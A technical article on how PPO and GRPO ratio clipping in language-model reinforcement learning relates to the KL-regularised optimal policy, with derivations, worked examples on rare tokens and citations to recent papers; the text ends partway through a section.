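# PPO ratio clipping and the policy that training reaches

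## PPO updates and the target they are meant to reach

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm and one of the standard ways to fine-tune a large language model after its initial training. The model generates answers to a batch of prompts, a reward function scores them, and a few gradient steps make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. The cycle then repeats with new answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant for mathematical reasoning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the cycle and simplifies the scoring.

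Both algorithms use a clip to keep each batch's change small. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio within one batch, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. It is less clear whether the clip also changes where training ends up. For a common form of the objective, we can check this by comparing the trained model with the best possible distribution over answers, which a short formula gives using only the original model and the rewards.

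### Policies, rewards and advantages

A language model produces text token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the prompt and the tokens so far make up the state s, and the model assigns a probability π(a|s) to every token a in its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning this assignment is the policy. The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

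π(y|x) = π(y₁|s₁) × π(y₂|s₂) × … × π(y_T|s_T)

Choosing a token only appends it to the text, so all the randomness comes from the policy. In the usual set-up, described in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every token gets zero reward except the last, which gets the score of the whole answer. The score may come from a reward model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks the final result. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for long mathematical reasoning, gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

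A raw score is hard to learn from because the same score can be good on a difficult prompt and poor on an easy one. Both algorithms therefore use an advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse than average a sampled answer or token is. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from each state. If the prediction rises when a token is added, that token gets credit. A token's advantage is a weighted sum of these changes from that token onward. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. It also has to learn accurate predictions for every token from a reward that arrives only at the end.

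GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that answer. With 64 answers per prompt, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, one correct answer with reward 1 among 63 wrong ones with reward 0 gets an advantage of about 7.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.13. If all 64 answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt produce no gradient.

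### From one batch to the next

Each iteration begins by freezing a copy of the current policy, called the old policy π_old. The old policy generates answers, the reward function scores them, and the algorithm computes the advantages. Training then splits the batch into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. One pass over the whole batch is an epoch, and PPO may make several. The updated policy then replaces π_old and generates fresh answers. *DeepSeekMath* took one gradient step per batch. *DAPO* generated 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and took 16 gradient steps on them.

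From the second step onwards, the policy in training differs from the one that generated the answers. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each token's advantage by a probability ratio, π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), which equals 1 at the start of the batch. The average of these products is the surrogate objective. The batch contains the states that the old policy visited, so the surrogate does not account for the different states that a changed policy would visit. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) examines this limitation in detail. The surrogate has the same value and slope as the true expected reward at the old policy, but this does not determine how large a step is safe.

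Their answer was a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy within which the batch is still a reliable guide. They measured distance by total variation, the probability mass that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

If α is the largest total variation at any state, the true expected reward is at least the surrogate's estimate minus a constant times α². The original constant is infinite for language models because it depends on discounting later rewards, which language-model training normally doesn't do. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for answers of at most T tokens, with a penalty of 2ξT(T − 1)α², where ξ is the largest absolute reward. For a one-token answer the penalty is zero, since the change can't affect any later states. For T = 1,000 and rewards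 between 0 and 1, the penalty is about 2 at α = 0.001, which is more than any policy could gain. So the theory supports taking small steps but doesn't give a practical size for them.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) maximises the surrogate under a hard limit on the average divergence from the old policy. This requires second-order information about the objective, and TRPO does not combine well with dropout or with networks that share parameters between policy and critic. A penalty on the divergence would be simpler, but Schulman and colleagues found no single penalty strength that suited different problems. PPO instead clips the ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, and needs only ordinary gradient steps. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped version averaged a normalised score of 0.82, against 0.74 for the best penalty version and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.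 Those policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units that chose continuous movements, so the result is weak evidence about policies that choose from vocabularies of many thousands of tokens.

### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

Nothing so far holds the model near its starting point over a long run. Training on reward alone can sacrifice fluency and variety for score, and developers often add a penalty for departing from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

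KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The objective for a prompt x is then

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over answers y drawn from π, and the coefficient β sets how much reward a given departure from the reference must earn. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO puts an estimate of it directly into the loss.

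The optimum follows in a few lines. Writing both terms as one sum over answers gives

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ].

Now multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

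The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximum, provided that the reward has an upper bound and the model can represent any distribution. This target is the reference distribution tilted towards high reward. The last equation also shows that any policy falls short of the best attainable value by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) treats this as a standard fact.

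Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes GRPO as optimising exactly this objective, but this omits at least one detail. Dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the reward by a different amount for each prompt but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the effective β in the exponent differs from the configured β. GRPO therefore need not settle exactly on the tilted target, which is the optimum of the stated objective, even without a clip.

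Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and Z(x) is the usual normalising constant. The posterior, π*, is the reference model updated on the information that its answers should score well. On this reading, KL-regularised training is variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again and notes that it already appeared in work on control as inference. The Bayesian view is useful in practice because it separates two reasons a training run can fail, a distinction Korbak and colleagues stress. The posterior may be the wrong target, or the algorithm may approximate the right target badly. Any effect of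 clipping on the policy that training reaches is part of the approximation.

### A prompt with a one-token answer

For example, suppose a prompt allows three answers, each a single token. The reference model gives A probability 0.90, B 0.099 and C 0.001. Only C is correct, so it has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. If β is 0.2, the weight exp(r/β) is exp(5), about 148.4, for C and 1 for the others, and Z is 0.999 + 0.1484 = 1.1474.

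| Token | Reference probability | Reward | Weight exp(r/β) | Target probability | Target ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 1 | 0.784 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.099 | 0 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 148.4 | 0.129 | 129 |

To reach the target, the probability of C has to rise about 129-fold, while those of A and B each fall by about 13%. The total variation between reference and target is only 0.128, the probability mass that moves to C. Because the clip ratio of 1.2 is far below 129, training can reach the target only over many batches.

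The target still favours A, a wrong answer, by a wide margin, because the KL penalty for moving most of the probability to a rare token is large even when that token is right. The reference model scores 0.001 on the objective, and the tilted target scores 0.0275. A policy that always answers C scores 1 − 0.2 × log(1,000), or −0.38, which is worse than no training. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same calculation in a general bound, in which the penalty for committing to one best token at every step grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any available token.

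The result is very sensitive to β. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a reference model that succeeds with probability p, the target succeeds with probability

p exp(1/β) / (p exp(1/β) + 1 − p),

a formula that *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) derives for a setting in which a teacher model takes the reference's place. With p = 0.001, C gets 0.0027 at β = 1 and 0.957 at β = 0.1. Dymetman suggests choosing the desired success rate first and working back to the coefficient; a rate of one half here needs a β of about 0.145.

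Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example, the reference distribution has an entropy of 0.33 nats and the target has 0.67. A run that reached this target would double the entropy, although reinforcement learning has a reputation for lowering it.

### The target token by token

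Real answers run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the clip acts on each token separately, so the target needs a token-level form as well. It comes from adding up π* over all answers that begin with the same text. Let V*(s) be β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) when the reference model completes the answer from state s, and let Q*(s,a) be the same quantity once token a has followed s. Then

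π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/β).

The difference Q* − V* acts as an advantage. It is positive for a token that improves the prospects of a high reward and negative for one that harms them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* derives the same result by working backwards one state at a time from the final token, where Q* is the reward. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write the optimum as exp((Q* − V*)/β), with no reference factor. This agrees with the version that has the factor, because their Q* already includes β log π_ref(a|s).

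In the one-token example, Q* is the reward and V* is β log Z, so the formula gives the numbers in the table. In a longer answer, the target's corrections to token probabilities can be much smaller. If the reference model succeeds 5% of the time from some state, and a token raises that chance to 10%, then at β = 0.2 the target multiplies the token's probability by about 1.9. A few batches of clipped updates can produce a change of that size.

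### Two anchors

The clip and the KL penalty compare the current policy with different earlier models. The clip uses the old policy, which is updated with every batch. A token whose probability rises 20% in one batch starts the next with a ratio of 1 and may rise again, so the clip doesn't stop the policy from drifting arbitrarily far in small steps. The KL penalty uses the reference model, which normally stays fixed for the whole run. If the probability of C climbs from 0.001 to 0.05 over several batches, its ratio to the old policy is back at 1 at the start of the next batch, while its ratio to the reference is 50.

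Only the fixed anchor appears in the formula for π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that PPO's objective also limits how far the policy moves at each step, but expresses doubt that Korbak and colleagues' result, convergence to a Bayesian posterior, holds under this implicit regularisation.

Some methods change the reference during training. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of every outer round, each of which contains many batches. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), if each round converges and the reward stays the same, each round contributes another factor of exp(r/β) to the optimum. After k rounds, the target is therefore the one for β/k, even though every round uses the same β. In the running example, a second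 round would raise C from 0.129 to about 0.957.

### When the KL penalty is zero

Many recent systems for training reasoning use no KL penalty. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) includes the penalty in its written objective but sets the coefficient β to 0. *DAPO* removes the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary.

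When β = 0, the formula for π* no longer applies because it divides by β. The objective is then just expected reward, and every distribution that puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward maximises it. The running example has one best answer, so the only optimal policy is to always answer C. If several answers tie for the highest reward, there are infinitely many optimal policies. For example, if B were also correct, always answering B, always answering C and any mixture of the two would all have an expected reward of 1.

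The natural benchmark is the limit of the tilted target as β shrinks towards zero. Wrong answers lose all their probability in this limit. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) shows that correct answers keep the relative probabilities the starting model gave them, provided the verifier only accepts or rejects. The limit is then the reference model conditioned on a correct answer. If B and C were both correct, it would give B 0.99 and C 0.01. Dymetman calls it the filtered model and proves that it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of all distributions that are always correct. An unregularised objective has no term that favours the filtered model over the other maxima. The filtered model is the benchmark because it adds only the requirement of correctness to the reference model.

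Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a trained model resembles this benchmark, so evaluations often report both mean@k and pass@k. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k sampled answers per problem (*DAPO* writes it avg@32, for 32 samples). Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. A model that solves every problem half the time has a mean@10 of about 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has the same mean@10, but its pass@10 is 50%.

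Dymetman cites several studies in which single-answer accuracy rose during training while pass@k at large k fell, sometimes below that of the original model. The filtered model could not produce that pattern on its own training prompts, since it always answers correctly wherever the reference has any chance of success. Trained models may show the pattern at least partly because a network cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman gives a toy case with five possible answers, three of them correct, and two imperfect candidates for the final policy. The first nearly copies the filtered model (total variation 0.07) but is right only 93% of the time. The second puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and is far from the filtered model (0.54), but it is right 98% of the time. At a small enough β, the second candidate scores higher on the objective.

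That argument is about which policy scores best, and it would hold even for a perfect optimiser. When β = 0 and several answers are correct, many policies tie for the highest score, so the final policy also depends on the path training takes. That path depends on the starting model, the learning rate, random sampling and the clip, which determines which tokens contribute to each update.

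## Which updates the clip blocks

PPO and GRPO apply the clip separately to every sampled token. Let r, written without arguments, stand for the token's probability ratio π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), and let A be its advantage. The token contributes

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A )

to the objective. The clip function leaves a ratio inside the clip range unchanged and replaces any other ratio with the nearer limit. Schulman and colleagues used one value, typically 0.2, for both ε_low and ε_high. *DAPO* introduced separate values, and Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective in this general form.

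The term rA is the token's contribution to the surrogate objective. PPO takes the smaller of rA and its clipped version, which gives a lower bound on the surrogate. This bound includes the full effect of any ratio change that makes the surrogate worse, but excludes any improvement beyond the clipping limit.

### The clip as a mask

A gradient step depends only on the slope of the objective. Where the minimum is rA, the slope is rA ∇log π(a|s), where ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that raises the token's probability fastest. Where the minimum is the clipped term, the objective is constant and the slope is zero. Qi and colleagues therefore write the clip as a mask M that multiplies the gradient:

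gradient = M × r × A × ∇log π(a|s)

- M = 0 if A > 0 and r > 1 + ε_high (the upper clip)
- M = 0 if A < 0 and r < 1 − ε_low (the lower clip)
- M = 1 otherwise

GRPO computes its advantages differently but uses the same mask, so Qi and colleagues count it as a variant of PPO. The table shows the cases with both limits set to 0.2.

| Advantage A | Ratio r | rA | Clipped term | Objective | Mask | Effect of the token's gradient |
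|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | raises its probability |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | raises its probability |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | none |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | none |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1 | lowers its probability |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 1 | lowers its probability |

The mask is zero only when a token's ratio has already passed a limit in the direction that its advantage favours, so it never blocks a move back towards a ratio of 1. A token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 0.5 still has a gradient that raises the ratio, and one with a negative advantage and a ratio of 1.5 still has a gradient that lowers it. Tokens reach these ratios because they share the network's parameters, so an update computed from one token also changes the probabilities of others, sometimes against their own advantages.

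Wang, He and colleagues (2019) explain in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that this one-sidedness comes from the minimum. If the objective were the clipped term alone, a positive-advantage token with a ratio of 0.5 would have its ratio clipped to a constant 0.8, so it would have no gradient and could stay stuck below its starting probability. Wang and colleagues tried this version on simulated control tasks, and it performed extremely badly.

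Training logs can make the mask seem to act more often than it does. The sample PPO code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records the share of tokens whose ratio lies outside the clip range, whatever the sign of the advantage. It would count four of the six rows in the table, but only two rows lose their gradient.

### Very large ratios with negative advantages

In the bottom row of the table, the clip puts no upper limit on the ratio. The gradient's weight is r times the advantage, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 gets fifty times the weight it would at a ratio of 1. A rare token can reach a ratio of 50 through a small rise in probability, such as from 0.0001 to 0.005.

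Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training agents for one-on-one matches in the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their distributed system trained on data from many policies, some of them far from the current one, and the resulting ratios could be huge. To keep such samples from dominating the update, they added a second bound for negative advantages, in a version they call dual-clip PPO:

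max( min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), cA ), with c > 1

If c is 3 and A is −1, a ratio of 5 gives an objective of −3 instead of −5, and the gradient is zero. In mask form, M is also 0 whenever A < 0 and r > c. Unlike the ordinary clip, this bound blocks updates that would move the ratio back towards 1. It prevents one very large step, but an unwanted token that has become much too probable gets no downward push from its own sample while its ratio is above c. Its probability can still fall in a later batch, when the ratio starts again from 1.

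### Ratios beyond the limit

Past the limit, a token's term in the objective is flat, so that term doesn't pull the ratio back. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that masking a token changes the loss but leaves the current and old policies as far apart as they were. A KL penalty towards the old policy instead shifts the effective advantage of each sample and, as *KLip-PPO* (2026) derives, removes no samples from the gradient.

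Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio past the limit, but it does not strictly bound the ratio. One large step can overshoot the limit, and momentum or the gradients of other tokens can then move the ratio further.

C, the rare correct token in the running example, can make this jump. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If one gradient step raises the logit of C by 0.5, its probability goes from 0.001 to about 0.00165. The ratio is now 1.65, although the mask was 1 when the step began. Momentum then adds part of the earlier gradients to the next step, so the probability of C can keep rising even after clipping sets its gradient to zero.

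Wang and colleagues prove that when tokens share parameters, a small step moves a token that is already past the limit even further out if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that pushes that token's ratio outwards. They checked about a million samples from control tasks and found that this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the upper limit was 1.2. The percentages may not carry over to language models, but the mechanism should, because language models also share parameters between tokens. They propose replacing the flat part of the objective with a slope that pushes the policy back, and using KL divergence instead of the ratio to decide when the slope applies.

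Across a whole batch, the clipped objective does discourage large steps somewhat. Gains stop counting at the limit but losses don't, so the average can fall if the policy moves too far and some samples move against their advantages. Schulman and colleagues measured the clipped objective along the first update of a simulated hopping robot and found that it peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy, then declined.

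### The first gradient step

If the training and sampling programs compute identical probabilities, every ratio is 1 at the start of a batch, so every mask is 1. The first gradient is then A ∇log π(a|s) for each token, whatever ε_low and ε_high are. Ratios can differ from 1 before training on the batch starts if there is a numerical mismatch between the two programs or the data came from an older policy.

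So unless there is such a mismatch, the clip does nothing in a run that takes one gradient step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the optimiser, and the clip doesn't limit it. In a run with 16 steps per batch, as in *DAPO*, the clip can act from the second step onwards.

The clip can block updates even if training passes over the batch only once. Each sampled answer is then used in just one gradient step, so any change in its ratios before that step comes from updates on other answers. A token can therefore lose its gradient before its own answer has contributed to any update. With several epochs, the answer's own earlier updates also change its ratios.

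### Tokens that the batch did not sample

PPO computes the ratio only for the sampled token, but each update changes the whole next-token distribution. With a softmax, a gradient step that increases the log-probability of a sampled token a raises its logit in proportion to 1 − π(a|s) and lowers the logit of every other token b in proportion to π(b|s). When the advantage is negative, both directions reverse.

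Suppose the batch contains only A at this state, with a negative advantage, and each token has its own adjustable logit, as in the simplified model that Park and colleagues analyse. A step that lowers A's probability from 0.90 to 0.80 raises B's from 0.099 to about 0.199 and C's from 0.001 to about 0.0013. A's ratio is 0.89, well inside the clip range. B and C have ratios of about 2.0 and 1.34, both above the usual upper limit, but the clip can't act on them because they weren't sampled and so have no terms in the objective. A's probability can fall to 0.72 before the lower clip stops its gradient.

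The clip applies only to sampled tokens, so it usually doesn't limit how far a rare token's probability can move. For example, a token with probability 0.001 is missing from about 94% of groups of 64 samples from the same state.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with at least three possible actions, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one can be infinite while the sampled action's ratio stays in range. Their proof sets the probability of an unsampled action to zero. Doing this to C would move only 0.001 of probability mass, so an infinite KL divergence need not mean a large change in behaviour. It is more worrying that total variation can be large while the ratio stays in range. If C is the only sampled token, A and B could swap probabilities, from 0.90 and 0.099 to 0.099 and 0.90, while C stays at 0.001. The total variation would be about 0.80, and the only ratio in the objective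 would still be 1. This sample alone is unlikely to cause such a swap, but the clip would not prevent it.

The general problem, according to Qi and colleagues, is that the clip tests |r − 1| for a single token drawn from the old policy, which is a very noisy estimate of the average over such tokens. Half that average is the total variation between the old and new policies.

### Where the KL penalty enters

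The mask multiplies the advantage, so its effect on the KL penalty depends on whether the penalty is part of the advantage. It is in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which subtracts the penalty from the reward, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). GRPO keeps the penalty in the loss instead, which *DeepSeekMath* justifies as a way to keep the advantage calculation simple. For one token, the two gradients are:

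- penalty in the reward: M r A′ ∇log π(a|s), where A′ is the advantage computed from the penalised reward
- penalty in the loss: M r A ∇log π(a|s) − β ∇K, where K is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model

Suppose C's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05 over several batches. C's reward of 1 pushes that probability up, and the penalty, with β = 0.2, pulls it down.

With the penalty in the reward, C scores 1 − 0.2 × log(50), or 0.22. The wrong answers are slightly below their reference probabilities and score about 0.01 each. Subtracting the average score under the current policy gives C an advantage of about 0.20, compared with 0.95 without the penalty. The gradient still raises C's probability, but less strongly. Once that probability passes 0.06, a ratio of 1.2, the upper clip's mask removes both the reward's and the penalty's contributions to C's gradient. If C were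 above its target probability of 0.129, its advantage would be negative, and its gradient would lower its probability until the lower clip stopped it. At the target, all penalised scores are equal and all advantages are zero, so the mask has nothing to remove.

When the penalty is in the loss, the mask depends on the sign of the reward's advantage alone, without the penalty. GRPO estimates the divergence for a sampled token as K = q − 1 − log q, where q is π_ref(a|s)/π(a|s), so the penalty adds β(q − 1) ∇log π(a|s) to the gradient. For C at a ratio of 1.1, the reward contributes a weight of about +1.05 (if GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation) and the penalty −0.20, so C rises. At a ratio of 1.25, the clip removes the reward's contribution but the penalty's is still −0.20, so C falls, which the clip alone would not cause. Each step taken while the reward term is clipped therefore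 applies the full penalty without the reward, as if β were larger for that token. More gradient steps per batch leave room for more of these steps.

The unmasked penalty can push the policy further from the old policy. Suppose a token with a positive advantage has a probability of 0.1 in the reference model and 0.02 in the old policy, and training has raised it to 0.026. Its ratio is 1.3, so the upper clip removes the reward term's gradient. The penalty still has a weight of about +0.57 and drives the ratio further past the limit, because the reference probability is higher than the current one.

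GRPO's penalty also has a problem that is independent of the clip. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that K estimates the KL divergence correctly on average but gives a biased gradient when used as a term in the loss. For tokens sampled from the current policy, its expected gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of the intended KL(π‖π_ref). When a token has risen far above its reference probability, the downward weight on it can never exceed β, whereas the penalty in the reward keeps growing with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In the running example, with no clip and no division by the standard deviation, C would settle at about 0.80 under this gradient instead of 0.129.

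After the first gradient step, the samples no longer come from the current policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that K should then be weighted by the probability ratio. GRPO omits this weight, which introduces another error.

Shah and colleagues compared several forms of the penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The form with an unbiased gradient, which puts a plain log-ratio in the reward, led to better results on both mathematics and unrelated science questions. These runs sampled from the current policy, so they compare only the gradients of the penalties. They don't measure how much it matters in practice that the clip treats the two placements differently.

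## Why rare tokens reach the limit first

The clip range is a range of ratios, so the change in probability that it permits depends on a token's starting probability. Multiplying the limits, 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high, by π_old and then subtracting π_old gives the allowed change, Δπ = π − π_old:

−ε_low π_old ≤ Δπ ≤ ε_high π_old

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, derive this interval for PPO in general. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, compare it with the change that is possible at all. No probability can go below 0 or above 1, so the possible change is

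−π_old ≤ Δπ ≤ 1 − π_old.

Like the ratio limits, the allowed change is not a strict bound, since tokens can overshoot it.

When a token's probability decreases, the allowed change is a fraction ε_low of the largest possible decrease, and this fraction is the same for every token. For increases, the fraction is ε_high π_old/(1 − π_old), which is tiny for a rare token. The table gives the figures for increases with ε_high = 0.2.

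| Old probability | Upper limit | Allowed gain | Possible gain | Allowed ÷ possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 | 0.999 | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.2% |
| 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.92 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 180% |

*DAPO* uses the rows for 0.01 and 0.9 to argue that the upper clip restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. A token at 0.9 would need a probability of 1.08 to reach the limit, so the upper clip never affects it. The same is true of any token whose old probability is above 1/(1 + ε_high), which is 0.833 when ε_high is 0.2 and 0.781 when it is 0.28.

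The row for 0.08 comes from Li and colleagues, who also point out that no single ε_high suits both ends of the table. For a token at 0.08 to gain 0.4 in one batch, ε_high would have to be 5. The clip would then allow a token at 0.8 to gain up to 4.0, although its probability can rise by only 0.2 before reaching 1.

In a comparison by Qi and colleagues, a rare token's probability rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², which gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clip range. A common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, which gives a ratio of 0.808, just inside a lower limit of 0.8, so the token keeps its gradient. Yet the common token's probability changes by 0.19, and the rare token's by only about 0.01.

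### How far one step carries a token

A narrow range matters only if tokens reach the edge of it, and the softmax makes this much more likely for rare tokens. Suppose again that each token has its own adjustable logit. A small gradient step on a sampled token a then changes log π(a|s) in proportion to

(1 − π(a|s))² + Σ_{b≠a} π(b|s)².

In the running example, the squared norm of the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is 1.82 for C, which has probability 0.001, and 0.020 for A, which has probability 0.90. With the same advantage and learning rate, C's log-probability changes about 92 times as much as A's. A step that takes C's ratio to the upper limit of 1.2 would change A's ratio by only about 0.2%. In absolute terms, however, A's probability changes about ten times as much as C's.

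Low-probability tokens also produce larger gradients in measurements on real models, which share parameters between tokens. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) finds that the size of a token's gradient, taken over all the model's parameters, is roughly proportional to 1 − π(a|s). In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the gradient from tokens with probabilities below 0.2 has 409% of the full gradient's length, compared with 50% for tokens above 0.8. A subset's gradient can be longer than the full one because contributions from different tokens may cancel, and because the full average includes many small gradients.

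Numerical mismatch between the sampling and training programs adds to the effect. A probability error of 0.0005 can raise the ratio of a token at 0.001 to 1.5, already past the upper limit, but changes the ratio of a token at 0.9 by less than 0.1%. Qi and colleagues compared the two programs on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and found that the ratios were highly volatile for rare tokens, while total variation was more stable. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports a wider spread of ratios at low probabilities.

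### Is a ratio limit unfair to rare tokens?

Whether ratio clipping over-penalises rare tokens, as Qi and colleagues conclude, depends on how we measure change. The tilted target gives two answers to a prompt the same multiplier, exp(r/β)/Z, if they have the same reward, however rare either is. A ratio limit treats tokens equally in this sense too, because with ε_high = 0.2 every token may gain up to log 1.2, or 0.18, in log-probability per batch.

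Suppose two one-token answers are correct, with reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01, and β is 1. The target multiplies both probabilities by 1.77, to 0.53 and 0.018. If each batch moves both probabilities exactly to the clipping limit, both answers need four batches to reach their targets. If the limit were instead a change of 0.05 in probability per batch, the rare answer could reach its target in one batch, while the common one would need five.

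Ratio clipping slows rare tokens most because only their probabilities can rise by a large factor. A token with probability p can rise by a factor of at most 1/p. One that starts at 0.5 can at most double, which takes four batches. C has to rise 129-fold to reach its tilted target, which takes at least 27 batches. Without a KL penalty, it would have to rise a thousandfold to reach certainty, which takes at least 38 batches. If the limit were instead 0.05 of probability mass per batch, C could reach its tilted target in three batches. These counts assume that every batch samples the token and moves it exactly to the limit. Overshooting would reduce the number of batches, and batches that don't contain the token would usually increase it.

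Rare actions are also at a disadvantage because the policy samples them less often. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified PPO that samples one action per step and moves its probability straight to the clipping limit. An action with probability p gains εp each time the policy samples it, so its own samples add an average of εp² per step, and an action ten times rarer gains a hundredth as much.

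In one example with three actions, the best has reward 1 and probability 0.2, the second-best has reward 0.5 and probability 0.6, and the worst has reward −50 and probability 0.2. With ε = 0.2, the expected probability of the best action falls to 0.176 after one step and to about 0.001 after six. The clip may not be the only cause of this drop. If the policy is a softmax over three logits, an exact, unclipped gradient step on expected reward also lowers the best action's probability at first, because the second-best action is much more common.

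### What each measure is good for

Probability mass is the right measure for deciding whether a batch is still a reliable guide. The trust-region argument uses total variation because a changed policy visits different states only to the extent that it moves mass. Besides the quadratic penalty, Qi and colleagues prove a linear one,

4ξ E[Σ_t TV(π_old(·|s_t), π(·|s_t))],

where ξ is again the largest absolute reward and the expectation runs over answers from the old policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy changes at only one state, and every answer passes through it. If the other tokens absorb the change, the rare token's rise from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² costs at most 0.04 of expected reward beyond the surrogate's estimate. For the common token's fall from 0.99 to 0.80, the corresponding figure is 0.76.

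If every token's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation could not exceed 0.1. But a total variation limit of 0.1 alone would still let token C's probability rise from 0.001 to 0.101, a ratio of 101. A ratio limit that held for every token would therefore be stricter than the trust-region argument requires, mainly for rare tokens.

Ratios measure how far a policy is from the tilted target, and they also determine how noisy the surrogate is. Each sampled token carries its ratio as a weight, and the average squared weight under the old policy is

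Σ_a π(a|s)²/π_old(a|s).

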